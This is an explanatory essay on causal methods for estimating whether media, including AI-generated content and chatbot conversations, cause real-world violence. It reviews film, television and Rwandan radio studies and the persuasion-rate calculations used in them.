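# Estimating whether AI-generated persuasion causes real-world violence: what methods from radio, television and social media research can show

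## What it means to say that a message caused violence

Research on media effects examines how what people read, hear and watch changes what they think and do. Some of it examines whether a broadcast, a film or a social network has led people to commit assaults, hate crimes or killings that they would not otherwise have committed. Scholars have studied media effects for close to a century, starting with the cinema, and for much of that time they relied on surveys and laboratory experiments. In the past two decades, economists and political scientists have turned to natural experiments, in which circumstances outside the researcher's control expose some people or places to a message and not others, in a way close to random. A hill that blocks a radio signal can create such an experiment, as can a film's release date.

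Generative AI has added two kinds of material. Public AI content is AI-made text, images, audio or video that many people can see, usually on social media. A private AI conversation is an exchange between one user and a chatbot, and its content depends on both. Methods built for broadcasting can measure the effect of either kind on violence only if their assumptions hold for it.

### From exposure to violence

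Several steps lie between a message and an attack. A person comes across the message, comes to believe something, forms an intention, perhaps takes a small action such as sharing a post or signing a petition, and in rare cases hurts someone. Surveys and platform records capture the early steps fairly easily. Violence is harder to study because it is rare, people hide it, and researchers are not allowed to try to produce it. Most evidence therefore concerns the early steps, and an effect on one step may not lead to an effect on the next.

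People often don't act on their intentions. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, reviewed research on exercise and other ordinary behaviour. People's stated intentions correlated with their later behaviour at 0.40 to 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. When experimenters changed people's intentions and then tracked what they did, the effect on behaviour was only 0.08 to 0.18. Intention and people's sense of control over the behaviour together accounted for 26% of the variation in exercise that people reported themselves, but only 12% of the variation in exercise that researchers measured objectively. These behaviours are legal and most people approve of them, and there is little reason to think that people act more readily on an intention to assault someone.

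Researchers sometimes blur these steps. Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, criticised an online study of nearly 8,000 people whose title presented it as evidence about action on climate change. The study had measured intentions to share information and to change habits. In experiments on AI persuasion, effects on attitudes have been uncorrelated with effects on behaviour, which is another reason to keep the steps separate.

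The most people drop out at the last step, between holding radical views and committing violence. In *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021) reviewed 127 studies and treated radical attitudes, intentions and behaviour as separate outcomes. They report that fewer than 1% of people with radical views ever commit radical violence, although nearly everyone who commits it holds such views. They use McCauley and Moskalenko's model, which has separate pyramids for opinion and action, with no fixed path between them.

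Suppose a campaign raises the share of people with radical views in a city of one million from 5% to 6%. That makes 10,000 new radicals and, at the rate above, fewer than 100 new attackers. This estimate assumes that the new radicals are as likely to attack as the existing ones. People who changed their minds after a few videos may well be the least committed, in which case the number of new attackers could be close to zero.

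Not everyone passes through the steps in order. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (Kunst, Obaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages of radicalization in an environment shaped by AI: exposure, reinforcement, integration into a group, and violent action. It offers these stages as a hypothetical guide, since people may move back and forth or drop out, and even someone ready for violence may need a trigger such as a personal crisis or an attack on their own group.

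### The missing comparison

Saying that a message caused an attack means that the attack would not have happened without the message. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, write this as two potential outcomes for each person, one with exposure and one without. Only one of them occurs, so researchers cannot observe what a single attacker would have done otherwise. They compare groups instead, and the comparison works only if the unexposed group shows what the exposed group would have done without the message.

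Such a comparison is rarely possible when people choose their own media. People who are already violent, or want to be, may seek out violent or hateful material, a problem known as reverse causality. A third factor, such as a rough neighbourhood or a violent home, can also lead to both the viewing and the violence.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) provides direct evidence that hostile people seek out hostile content. The study recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020 and matched it with their survey answers. A small group who had already shown high racial and gender resentment in the surveys accounted for most viewing of extremist channels, and often subscribed to them. Only 3% of participants who subscribed to neither these channels nor milder "alternative"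 ones watched a video from either type after a recommendation. However, the recording began after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019, so the study could not identify people whom the older system had already drawn in.

The wider literature has the same problem. Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022), in *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, found 49 observational studies and only 4 experiments. In the observational studies, exposure to radical content online had correlations of between 0.2 and 0.3 with radical attitudes and with radical behaviour. In the experiments, a single exposure shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.04, and the margin of error included zero. Reverse causality would explain the gap, but so would one viewing having a weaker effect than months of viewing. Studies that measure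 viewing and attitudes at the same time cannot separate the two explanations.

*Persistent Effects of Violent Media Content* (Lindo, Swensen and Waddell, 2019) concludes that a credible estimate of media's effect on violence requires an external factor that changes what people watch and is otherwise unrelated to violence. Experimenters can introduce such a factor in a laboratory, but researchers studying real-world violence have to find one.

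### How researchers find a comparison

An identification strategy is the source of variation a study uses, together with the assumptions that let researchers interpret a difference in outcomes as a causal effect. The estimand is the exact causal quantity the study is designed to measure. An example from an invented country illustrates both: a radio station starts a nightly programme that urges attacks on a minority.

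Suppose the station covers only the north. Monthly attacks there rise from 40 to 55, while in the south they rise from 30 to 35. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the unexposed group from the change in the exposed group, so it attributes 15 − 5 = 10 attacks a month to the programme. This assumes that without the programme, monthly attacks in the north would also have risen by 5.

The estimate depends on whether we assume that attacks in the north would have grown by the same number as in the south or by the same proportion. If we assume the same proportion, they would have reached about 47, and the estimate drops to about 8. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, treat this choice of scale as a substantive assumption and recommend showing results on more than one scale.

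Now suppose that hills block the signal in some northern villages. Reception can then serve as an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts exposure and that researchers assume affects the outcome only through that exposure. This assumption, called the exclusion restriction, fails if the same hills also slow down the police. A study of Rwandan radio during the 1994 genocide used terrain in this way. Lindo and colleagues used a less obvious instrument to study a televised fighting contest. They took each county's ratings for the same channel and time slot before the contest existed, when the slot carried quite different programmes.

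Researchers often know who could have heard a message but not who did. If a phone company gives 1,000 randomly chosen customers free access to a programme, perhaps only 400 of them will listen. The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of offering access to all 1,000, including the 600 who didn't listen, so it is usually smaller than the average effect on the 400 who did.

A spillover is an effect on people or places that were not themselves exposed. For example, a broadcast that reaches only the north might lead a listener there to talk a cousin in the south into joining an attack. Because the cousin counts as unexposed, the difference in violence between the two regions understates the broadcast's effect.

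Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose a programme raises the share of people who take part in attacks from 1.0% to 1.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a study needs about 43,000 people in each group. If only one person in 100,000 would otherwise take part, detecting the same proportional increase requires about 43 million people in each group.

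Experiments can be too small to detect an effect even when the outcome is far more common than violence. *Persuasion*, a survey of the field by DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), describes an advertising trial with more than 1.5 million Yahoo users. Only 64% of the people assigned to the advertisements saw them. The assigned group bought 3% more than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. A study of violence that finds no effect may also have been too small, which is one reason to check its margin of error before treating the result as reassuring.

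### The persuasion rate

A difference of 0.2 percentage points between two regions says little by itself about how persuasive a programme is, because most people in the covered region may never have tuned in. DellaVigna and Gentzkow put different studies on a common footing with the persuasion rate: the share of exposed people, among those who would not otherwise have acted, whom the message moves to act. The formula is

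f = 100 × [(yT − yC) / (eT − eC)] × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here T is the group with more exposure and C is the comparison group. In each group, y is the share that acts and e is the share that receives the message, while y0 is the share that would act if nobody received the message.

In the invented station example, 30% of people listen in covered places and 10% listen elsewhere, perhaps while travelling. Participation in attacks is 1.2% in covered places and 1.0% elsewhere, and would be 0.9% with no exposure. Dividing the difference in participation (0.002) by the difference in listening (0.20) gives 0.01. Dividing that by 0.991, the share of people who would not take part without exposure, barely changes it. So f is about 1%, meaning that the programme causes roughly one in a hundred listeners who would not otherwise have taken part to do so.

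DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate the 0.9%, y0, from the other four numbers, assuming that exposure is random and f is the same for everyone. The last term matters far more when the behaviour is common. In their example, mailers raise voter turnout by one percentage point, 10% of the target group receives one, and 80% would have voted anyway, so the persuasion rate is 50%.

A message that persuades only 1% of its audience can still account for about half of the violence its audience commits. Jun and Lee (2024) call the 1% the forward rate and distinguish it from the backward rate, which is the share of exposed people who acted that would not have done so without the message. Suppose 30,000 of the 100,000 people in the covered places listened to the programme. If 270 of them would have joined the attacks anyway and the programme persuaded another 300, the backward rate is 300 out of 570, or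 about 53%. Courts and the public usually have the backward rate in mind when they ask whether a message was to blame, so a low forward rate does not settle the question.

Both calculations rest on strong assumptions, including that the message deters nobody from violence and that listeners resemble everyone else. The second assumption is hard to check with the data. In their earlier paper, Jun and Lee calculate the possible rates for a whole population without it. Applied to the invented numbers, their formulas allow anything from 0.2% to 71%, because 70% of people in covered places never listened and nobody knows how they would have reacted. The 1% describes, at best, the people who listen because the signal reaches them. According to the published abstract of *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, the usual measure also often overstates the true rate.

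The formula also treats exposure as yes or no, so a person who heard the programme once counts the same as one who heard it every night for a year. And it assumes that each person responds only to their own exposure, although organised violence often involves people recruiting others. If listeners recruit neighbours who never tuned in, participation in covered places rises and f comes out too high, because the formula counts the increase as persuasion of listeners. If they recruit people in uncovered places, f comes out too low.

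DellaVigna and Gentzkow do not expect the persuasion rate to be the same across settings, because it depends on the message, the sender and what the audience already believes. A rate measured for radio therefore can't be used as an estimate for a chatbot.

### Persuasion, coordination and time

The persuasion rate counts everyone who acted because they were exposed to a message, even if the message didn't persuade them. Media can affect violence in at least three ways, only one of which works by changing beliefs.

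Persuasion changes what people think of a target group, or what they regard as justified. Coordination helps people who already agree to find one another, pick a time and feel less alone in acting. A FREE Policy Briefs summary of research on Russian social media suggests that easier coordination may matter most for acts that are illegal or stigmatized, where open recruitment is risky. The underlying study, *Social Media and Xenophobia* by Petrova, Bursztyn and colleagues, found stronger effects on hate crimes with several perpetrators, as expected if coordination played a part. Its survey experiment also found signs of persuasion, so the two can operate together.

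The last way a message can affect violence is by taking up people's time. Someone who spends the evening in a cinema is not spending it in a bar, and researchers call the resulting fall in violence "incapacitation". This fall can hide an increase caused by the film's content. In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, Dahl and DellaVigna (2008) found indirect evidence that violence on screen makes crime more likely, but this effect was smaller than the reduction from drawing people away from more dangerous activities. The total effect of a film's release and the effect of its content are different estimands, and in this study they had opposite signs. A long evening with a chatbot also takes up time, regardless of what the chatbot writes.

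### Public AI content and private AI conversation

Public AI content resembles the media that the older methods were built to study. The same video reaches many people, it may reach some places or groups before others, and outsiders can at least view it. The first difficulty is recognising that it is AI-generated. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) lists reliable detection as the first of four things a study needs. The others are a baseline from before the change, a judgement of how controlled or sprawling the setting is, and an account of other influences. Few studies come close to meeting these requirements. Of 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment, only nine claimed to measure any impact, and all nine used one-off experiments or surveys on narrow topics.

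Private AI conversations are harder to study, first because researchers can't easily get access to them. Lai and colleagues note that when patients ask a chatbot about their symptoms, the answer may never reach anyone else, and that linking it to a health outcome would require the AI company's cooperation and raise serious privacy questions. The same problems arise when a user talks to a chatbot about a grudge.

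Even with complete records, reverse causality would still be a problem, because a chatbot's replies depend on what the user types, whereas a radio programme is the same for every listener. Kunst and colleagues describe users as co-constructors of what they read, since the system adapts to them during the conversation. An angry user may therefore get angrier text because he was already angry. Kunst and colleagues also note that the evidence for chatbots leading people towards violence over longer periods is mainly anecdotal.

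An instrument such as a service outage can change who has access to a chatbot at a given hour. It would measure the average effect of access across all conversations, including those about homework, recipes or loneliness and the very rare one about an attack.

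## Film and television: from laboratory studies to crime records

### What the laboratory studies found

Laboratory experiments from the 1960s onwards found considerable support for the view that watching violence makes people more aggressive. They found little support for catharsis, a leading theory among psychologists until about 1960, which held that watching violence makes people less aggressive.

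In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign children or students to watch a few minutes of violent scenes or a nonviolent clip, then observe how they treat one another. Some early studies allowed children to attack each other physically. Later ones used milder measures, such as bursts of noise, physical arousal or stated attitudes towards violence. Participants who had just seen the violent clips were more aggressive, and because the researchers had assigned the clips, reverse causality could not explain the difference.

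In 2000, the American Medical Association and five other health organisations jointly warned about media violence. In 2009, the American Academy of Pediatrics stated that the debate "should be over".

Lindo and colleagues accept that the experiments show a short-run rise in aggression, but list three weaknesses. Participants watch material they might never choose, they watch it in a laboratory rather than in their ordinary surroundings, and researchers observe them only briefly. One three-day experiment, for example, was presented as the first to test cumulative effects over a relatively long period. The measures also differ greatly from assault, since a participant who gives someone a blast of noise breaks no law and risks no injury.

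### Weekend audiences and same-day assaults

Dahl and DellaVigna combined American police records with estimates of cinema audiences for every Friday, Saturday and Sunday from 1995 to 2004. They estimated audiences by dividing box-office takings by the average ticket price, and classified films using 0-to-10 violence scores from the website kids-in-mind.com. Films scoring 8 or more, such as *Hannibal*, counted as strongly violent, those scoring 5 to 7, such as *Spider-Man*, as mildly violent, and the rest, such as *Runaway Bride*, as nonviolent. The crime data covered 2.27 million assaults, including cases of intimidation, from 1,781 police agencies that recorded the date and hour, but did not include the largest American cities.

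In this study, the audience for violent films varies with the release schedule. On some weekends 12 million people watched a strongly violent film, and on others almost nobody did. A raw comparison of those weekends is misleading because ticket sales peak in early summer and at holidays, when assaults are high anyway. With controls only for the year, an extra million viewers of strongly violent films was associated with 3% more assaults, but larger audiences for nonviolent films were associated with more assaults too. The association for strongly violent films turned negative once Dahl and DellaVigna controlled for the day of the week, the time of year and holidays.

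Weather was another problem, because rain fills cinemas and also reduces assaults. Dahl and DellaVigna predicted each film's audience from its audience the following weekend, since attendance falls in a regular way after a release. Rain one weekend should have little effect on attendance the next, so the predicted audience can serve as an instrument free of the current weekend's weather.

The table gives the estimated change in assaults for each extra million viewers.

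| Time of day | Strongly violent films | Mildly violent films | Nonviolent films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. to noon | −0.5% | −1.1% | −0.3% |
| Noon to 6 p.m. | −0.3% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| 6 p.m. to midnight | −1.3% | −1.1% | −0.6% |
| Midnight to 6 a.m. | −1.9% | −2.1% | −0.6% |

Only the evening and night figures for violent films are statistically significant at the 5% level. *Hannibal* drew about 10 million people on its opening weekend, and by these estimates it reduced assaults by 4.4% in the evening and 6.5% at night. Across all violent films, the net effect was about 1,000 fewer assaults per weekend.

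The evening reduction is due to incapacitation, meaning that people cannot commit crimes elsewhere while they are in the cinema. Dahl and DellaVigna call it voluntary because cinemagoers, unlike prisoners, choose where they spend the time. Violent films appeal especially to young men, who commit more crime than most people, so these films should reduce evening crime more than a romantic comedy would.

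The reduction was larger in the early hours, after most viewers had left the cinema, probably because they had had a quieter night. American cinemas in this period did not serve alcohol, and people who spent the evening at one may have drunk less and gone to bed earlier. Consistent with this, the drop was larger for assaults involving alcohol or drugs, and larger among offenders just over the legal drinking age than among those just under it.

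### The film or the next-best evening

Dahl and DellaVigna set out a simple model of what their estimate measures. They call people with a strong taste for violent films "young" and everyone else "old". If x is the young share of a film's audience, the effect of more viewers on violence is

β = x(αy − σy) + (1 − x)(αo − σo)

Here α is the violence that results from an evening at the film, and σ is the violence that results from whatever the person would otherwise have done. The subscripts refer to the young and the old. Because the formula includes σ, β compares the film with the viewer's alternative evening. A laboratory experiment does not involve σ, because it compares a violent clip with a neutral one.

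The two comparisons can give opposite results and both be correct. Suppose that for a certain group of young men, a night in bars leads to 10 assaults, a gentle film to 3 and a violent film to 5. A laboratory study comparing the two films would find that the violent one adds 2 assaults. If the violent film draws all these men away from the bars, police records will show 5 fewer assaults.

The most useful comparison depends on the decision. A government that wants to restrict violent films needs to know what the audience would do instead. The laboratory comparison is better suited to exposure that people don't choose, such as a violent trailer during a family programme.

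Dahl and DellaVigna also tried to make the laboratory comparison with their own data. If violence on screen had no effect of its own, β should become more negative in proportion to the share of violence-prone people in the audience. At night it goes from −0.60 for nonviolent films to −2.05 for mildly violent ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that strongly violent films raise the violence-prone share by the same amount again. β should then be −3.50, but it is actually −1.92, and the gap of about 1.6 percentage points would be the effect of the violence itself. Dahl and DellaVigna did the same kind of calculation with their own estimates of who watched which films, and found indirect evidence that violent content increases crime.

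This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for an overall reduction in assaults. It depends on assumptions about who was in the audience, and the margins of error for violent and nonviolent films overlap.

A national average can also hide local differences. *Advertising, Movies and Crime*, a market-by-market analysis, found that violent films were associated with less violent crime in some markets, more in others, and no clear change in the rest. Some increases will appear by chance when researchers test many markets. But the model also allows for real differences, because a film prevents less violence in a town where people would otherwise spend a quiet evening at home.

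Dahl and DellaVigna found no increase in assaults on the Monday and Tuesday after a violent release, or one, two or three weeks later, so offenders do not seem to have simply postponed their assaults. The strongest objection to the study is that it cannot detect slower effects. It compares weekends with each other, and if years of violent films gradually change what people regard as normal, that change is present whether or not a violent film has just opened. Every viewer could have been slightly more hostile in 2004 than in 1995 and the estimates would be the same. Dahl and DellaVigna acknowledge that such cumulative effects could be substantial.

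### A fighting contest on cable television

To study slower effects, researchers need places that differ in exposure for longer than a weekend. Lindo and colleagues found such differences in the audience for *The Ultimate Fighter*, a reality series in which mixed-martial-arts fighters live together and compete for a contract. The series began on the American cable channel Spike TV in January 2005 and brought the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), which organises such fights, to a mass audience.

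Lindo and colleagues' instrument works because people tend to keep watching the same channel at the same hour. In November 2004, Spike TV's Monday slot mostly carried a comedy show made from Japanese game-show footage. Counties where more people watched that slot had more viewers for the fights two months later. But Spike marketed itself to men, and counties with high ratings in that slot already had higher and faster-rising violent crime. Both differences disappeared when the researchers controlled for the channel's overall ratings, in effect comparing counties that watched equal amounts of Spike TV but at different times.

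The crime data came from monthly reports by 8,750 municipal police agencies between 2001 and 2016. A first-season rating one percentage point higher reduced violent crime by an estimated 6.4% over the following five years. Assaults fell by 6.3%, while murders did not change. The decline began in the month of the premiere and continued between seasons before fading.

Time spent watching the series can't explain this, since only 0.5% of violent crimes happen on Monday nights. Lindo and colleagues suggest that new fans later spent time on other fights and related activities, which they call follow-on incapacitation. The fighting may also have repelled viewers or made them more afraid of injury, and the data cannot separate these explanations. Another analysis, of 91 live UFC events, found 1.7% fewer assaults in the hour after each event began.

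The size of the main estimate is the best reason to doubt it. In the average county, one rating point is about 12,000 people, or 1% of residents, and the estimated reduction is 96 violent crimes a month, or almost one a year for every ten viewers. If only those viewers changed their behaviour, they must previously have committed at least 6.4% of the county's violent crime, even if they all stopped offending. The estimate would be more plausible if the series also influenced people who did not watch it at first, such as viewers' friends, which it may have done. Otherwise, some other difference between the counties probably accounts for part of the decline, although their crime rates had not diverged before the premiere.

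Researchers had already argued over a similar design. Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine used earlier MTV ratings to estimate that the series *16 and Pregnant* reduced teenage births. David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner objected that places where MTV was popular already had different birth levels and trends. Lindo and colleagues controlled for overall channel ratings with this dispute in mind. They describe their result as one data point and advise against basing strong policy on it.

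### A film that promoted the Ku Klux Klan

Unlike *Hannibal* and *The Ultimate Fighter*, D. W. Griffith's 1915 silent film *The Birth of a Nation* urged viewers to hate a group of people. It portrayed Black Americans as predators and the Ku Klux Klan as heroes. The original Klan, a white supremacist group formed in the South after the Civil War, had disbanded decades earlier. William Simmons founded a second Klan in Georgia six months after the film's premiere, and advertised for members next to the film's showtimes in Atlanta.

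Ang (2023) used the unusual distribution of the 1915 film *The Birth of a Nation* as a natural experiment. The film lasted three hours and needed special projection equipment and an orchestra, so touring companies took it from town to town for nearly five years. Ang dated its first showing in 621 counties using notices in a trade magazine and more than 6,000 newspaper advertisements. Studying a film from 1915 also avoids a problem with modern audiences, who have seen so much violence on screen that the effect of one more film reveals little about media as a whole. The American Psychological Association estimated in 1993 that the average American had seen nearly 200,000 violent acts on television by the age of 18.

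Ang estimated short-run effects with a form of difference-in-differences, using other counties in the same state as the comparison. In the first five weeks, the weekly probability of a lynching rose by 0.11 percentage points, about four times the average of 0.03%. Race riots rose by a similar proportion.

These increases rest on very few events. Only 15 of the counties that showed the film had a lynching or race riot in the following year, and Ang describes the estimates as highly imprecise. The standard test gives p-values of 0.06 for lynchings and 0.30 for riots. Ang also assigned the counties random false arrival dates 500 times. Only two of those repetitions produced a larger increase in lynchings than the real dates did, but about 7% produced a larger increase in riots. The evidence is therefore fairly good for lynchings but weak for riots. Ang found little sign of more violence after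 screenings of *Mickey*, a hugely popular 1918 comedy, so the arrival of a popular film is not enough to explain the result.

A before-and-after comparison could not work for the Klan, because the new organisation did not exist before the film. Ang instead used the presence of a theatre in a county in 1914 as an instrument for whether the film was shown there. By this estimate, a screening made a county 66 percentage points more likely to have a Klan chapter by 1930. Comparing counties that did and did not show the film, with the same controls, gives only 11 points.

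The exclusion restriction requires that theatres affected the Klan only by showing this film. It would fail if towns with theatres were better places to start any organisation. Ang's best check comes from Kansas, whose governor banned the film. Counties with a theatre in 1914 were about 15 percentage points more likely to have a Klan chapter later in other states, but 14 points less likely in Kansas. The margin of error for Kansas is wide, but it excludes the 15-point increase seen elsewhere. Kansas is only one state, though, and may have differed in other ways.

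Ang gives two reasons for the gap between 66 and 11 points. Some screenings left no surviving advertisement, which would make the direct comparison too low. Distributors also preferred prosperous towns, while the Klan, according to earlier historians, recruited mainly from the lower middle class. Ang's later work undermines the second reason. In *Pure Americanism*, Ang and Chinoy (2026) assembled 126,000 names of Klansmen, linked them to census records, and found that members were disproportionately well-off, with an average occupational income score at the 69th percentile. If prosperous men joined readily, either missing advertisements account for most of the gap or the instrument is flawed, so 66 points looks more like an upper limit than a best estimate.

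*Pure Americanism* also identifies military service as a cause of the Klan's growth. White men drafted into the army through the First World War lottery were about twice as likely to join the Klan as comparable men who were not drafted. *Reconciliation Narratives* (Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues, 2023) found that screenings of *The Birth of a Nation* increased military enlistment, so some of the film's effect on the Klan may have come through the army.

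Robert Kaestner, one of the critics of the *16 and Pregnant* study, rejects Ang's findings. His *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"* calls the analysis "ill-conceived and poorly executed" and argues that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise and fall. Econ Journal Watch published the critique in September 2023 without a response from Ang, because Kaestner finished it too late for the editors to invite one. His historical argument does not settle the question, because historians could be right about why the Klan grew nationally even if the film influenced where it grew.

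Ang also estimates that counties where the film was shown had 1.2 more hate crimes per 100,000 residents each year between 2000 and 2018, an increase of 85% relative to the average. This is the least secure of the results, because places with a theatre in 1914 may have diverged from places without one over the following century for reasons unrelated to the film.

### Depicting violence and advocating hatred

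The most plausible reason that *The Birth of a Nation* increased violence, while the modern films and fights reduced it, is that it advocated hatred of a group. It presented violence against that group as heroic and showed an organisation that carried it out. Thrillers and cage fights show people hurting one another but do not present anyone as a target for the audience.

Homicide records fit this explanation. In states where the film reached more people, killings of minorities rose over the following decade, while killings of white people did not. The general arousal that laboratory studies measure would not be expected to affect only one group of victims.

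Ang finds signs of several mechanisms. The new Klan imitated the film by adopting uniform white robes and burning crosses, which the original Klan had never done. Coordination probably mattered for the immediate violence, because the counties that had a lynching or riot after a screening had more racial violence in their past. There is also evidence of persuasion from a 1931 study, in which white schoolchildren expressed more prejudice against Black people after watching the film, and the change persisted.

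A rough calculation from state membership figures gives a persuasion rate of 18%, or about one new Klan member for every six white, native-born men who saw the film. The underlying estimate is not statistically significant at the usual level. It also measures only whether men joined the Klan, and many members may never have attacked anyone.

The films and the studies of them differed in more than advocacy. Audiences in 1915 had little experience of cinema, lynchings involve crowds, unlike most assaults, and Ang followed counties for far longer than three weeks. No one has compared a hateful film with a merely violent one under the same conditions, so the role of advocacy remains an inference.

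Ang's findings depended heavily on the length of the follow-up. Records show only five chapters of the new Klan before the end of 1919, when the film's tour finished, and 1,047 by 1925. A study that counted assaults on screening days would have missed almost all of that growth.

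## Radio signals and violence

### How hills create a comparison

FM radio waves travel roughly in straight lines, so a hill can block a broadcast from reaching one village while people in the next village hear it clearly. This allows a finer comparison than Ang could make between counties with and without a theatre, though chatbots have no local signal of this kind.

Benjamin Olken's *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009) was the first study to use a similar design. It compared trust and participation in village government across Indonesian villages where mountains blocked television and radio signals to different degrees. Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) applied the approach to the Rwandan genocide.

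After seizing control of Rwanda's government, extremists from the Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority between April and July 1994. Soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians took part. A year earlier, Hutu hardliners had founded a radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which drew a large audience with popular music, gossip and call-in shows. During the genocide, its presenters called for the extermination of Tutsis and made clear that the new government would not punish the killers.

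Yanagizawa-Drott used engineering software to predict RTLM's signal in squares of 90 by 90 metres, based on the position, height and power of its two transmitters and a digital map of the terrain. A village's coverage is the share of its land where an ordinary receiver would have picked up the station. Average coverage was 19%, and only about a tenth of villages had coverage of half or more.

Simply comparing villages with high and low coverage would mislead, because the station's founders chose where to put the transmitters. The main one stood on Mount Muhe in the north-west, where leading hardliners had their political base and relatively few Tutsis lived. To account for influences on reception that might also affect violence, Yanagizawa-Drott controlled for distance from the transmitter and for each village's altitude and ruggedness. He also compared villages only with others in the same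 commune, a local district with about eight villages in his data. The remaining variation in reception comes mostly from whether a hill happens to block the signal.

The main regression is

log(h) = βr + controls + commune effect + error

Here h is the number of people from the genocide trials in a village, r is the village's radio coverage on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is the effect of going from no coverage to full coverage. Commune effects account for 72% of the variation in coverage, so the estimate depends on the remaining variation within communes.

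Yanagizawa-Drott found that this remaining variation in signal was unrelated to the village characteristics he could measure, though nobody can prove that it is random. His data on ethnicity, literacy and housing covered only whole communes, so he could not check whether villages with a clear signal had more Tutsi residents, or poorer residents, than nearby villages where a hill blocked the signal.

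### More coverage, more prosecutions

The trials took place in gacaca courts, community courts that Rwanda set up in 2001 to deal with hundreds of thousands of suspects. They prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, which Yanagizawa-Drott calls militia violence, and about 432,000 for individual violence. "Militia violence" is a loose label, since the legal category also covered officials, people who incited others and people accused of rape.

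Full coverage raised the number of people prosecuted by an estimated 62–69% compared with no coverage. Few villages came near full coverage, so the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise, or 23 percentage points, is a better guide. A rise of that size increased participation by an estimated 12–13%. The estimates were 13–14% for militia violence and 10–11% for individual violence, though the estimate for individual violence is significant only at the 10% level.

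Prosecutions might have differed in villages that could receive RTLM simply because those villages had access to radio, regardless of what it broadcast. To test this, Yanagizawa-Drott mapped the coverage of the state station, Radio Rwanda, and found that it had no effect on prosecutions. When he included both stations, the RTLM estimate barely changed. Radio Rwanda had also carried some anti-Tutsi propaganda, though much less extreme, and it was largely inactive in the first weeks of the genocide. The test is good evidence against an effect of radio access in general, but it cannot identify which part of RTLM's output mattered.

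Data on Radio Rwanda's coverage also help answer the objection that prosecutions are a poor measure of violence. After the genocide it was the only station in the country, and its broadcasts could have encouraged witnesses to come forward. If they had, villages with good coverage should have had more trials, but they did not. RTLM went off the air in July 1994, so it could not have publicised the courts. Another bias would make the estimate too low, because fewer Tutsis survived to testify where the killing was worst.

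As a further check, Yanagizawa-Drott used a survey from 1999–2000 in which women in about 2,400 households reported how many of their children had died. Mortality was higher where RTLM coverage was better, but only in households that had lived in the village during the genocide, and mainly among sons. The concentration among sons is consistent with killers having targeted men and boys more than women and girls. The survey counted deaths from all causes and missed families with no survivors, but its errors differ from those in the court data, and the two sources give consistent results.

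### Violence in neighbouring villages

RTLM also seems to have affected villages that could not hear it. When the share of people within 10 kilometres who had coverage rose by one standard deviation, or 18 percentage points, militia violence in a village rose by 48%. Coverage between 10 and 20 kilometres away made no difference, and Yanagizawa-Drott found no spillover for individual violence.

This effect is much larger than the direct one because it comes from far more people. An average village had 4,850 residents and about 96,600 people living within 10 kilometres. Each additional person with coverage nearby had about a fifth of the effect of one in the village itself.

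A false spillover could appear if the software predicted a village's own signal badly, because coverage in neighboring villages would then provide additional information about that signal. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that this error would produce a coefficient of 0.16 if the predictions were as accurate as engineers had found the same method to be. The actual estimate was 2.04. Even much worse predictions would produce a coefficient of only 0.42, which is below 0.53, the lower end of the estimate's margin of error.

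Researchers usually interpret these spillovers as listeners recruiting others. Perpetrators described reinforcements arriving from the surrounding hills and pressuring local men to join in. *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) raises a simpler possible explanation. Gacaca courts tried people where the crime happened, whatever their home village. If a militia member heard RTLM at home and killed someone in the next village, his case would therefore count as a spillover even though he had recruited nobody. The radio would still have contributed to the killing, but the division between direct and indirect effects would be partly an artefact of court procedure.

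### From villages to a national total

To estimate how much violence the station caused in the whole country, Yanagizawa-Drott worked out how many people the courts would have prosecuted in each village without it. For militia violence, the calculation is

prosecutions without RTLM = h × exp(−0.505r − 2.04n)

where n is the share of people within 10 kilometres who had coverage. Take an invented village with 60 militia prosecutions, 10% coverage of its own and 15% coverage nearby. The formula gives 42 prosecutions without the station, so it attributes 18 to RTLM. If we leave out the spillover term, it gives 57, so only 3 of the 18 come from the village's own coverage.

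Yanagizawa-Drott added up the results for 1,065 villages and scaled the total to all 1,513 in the country. He repeated this 500 times with different values of the coefficients, drawn from within their margins of error, and took the average. For individual violence, he used only the direct effect.

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Share | Through neighbouring villages |
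|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | 77,000 | 22,000 | 29% | 16,000 |
| Individual | 432,000 | 28,000 | 6.5% | none found |
| All | 509,000 | 51,000 | 10% | 16,000 |

The parts add up to slightly less than the total because of rounding. More than half of the 51,000 comes from individual violence, where the statistical evidence is weakest. The spillover figure is also very uncertain. At the lower end of its margin of error, the number attributed to RTLM in the invented village falls from 18 to about 7.

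The total of 51,000 omits two effects that work in opposite directions. The study compares villages within a commune, so it cannot detect anything that raised violence equally in all of them. If the broadcasts emboldened a commune's leaders, who then organised killings in every village, the total is too low. But if someone had jammed RTLM, the organisers might have spread their message by other means, so the total may overstate what jamming would have prevented.

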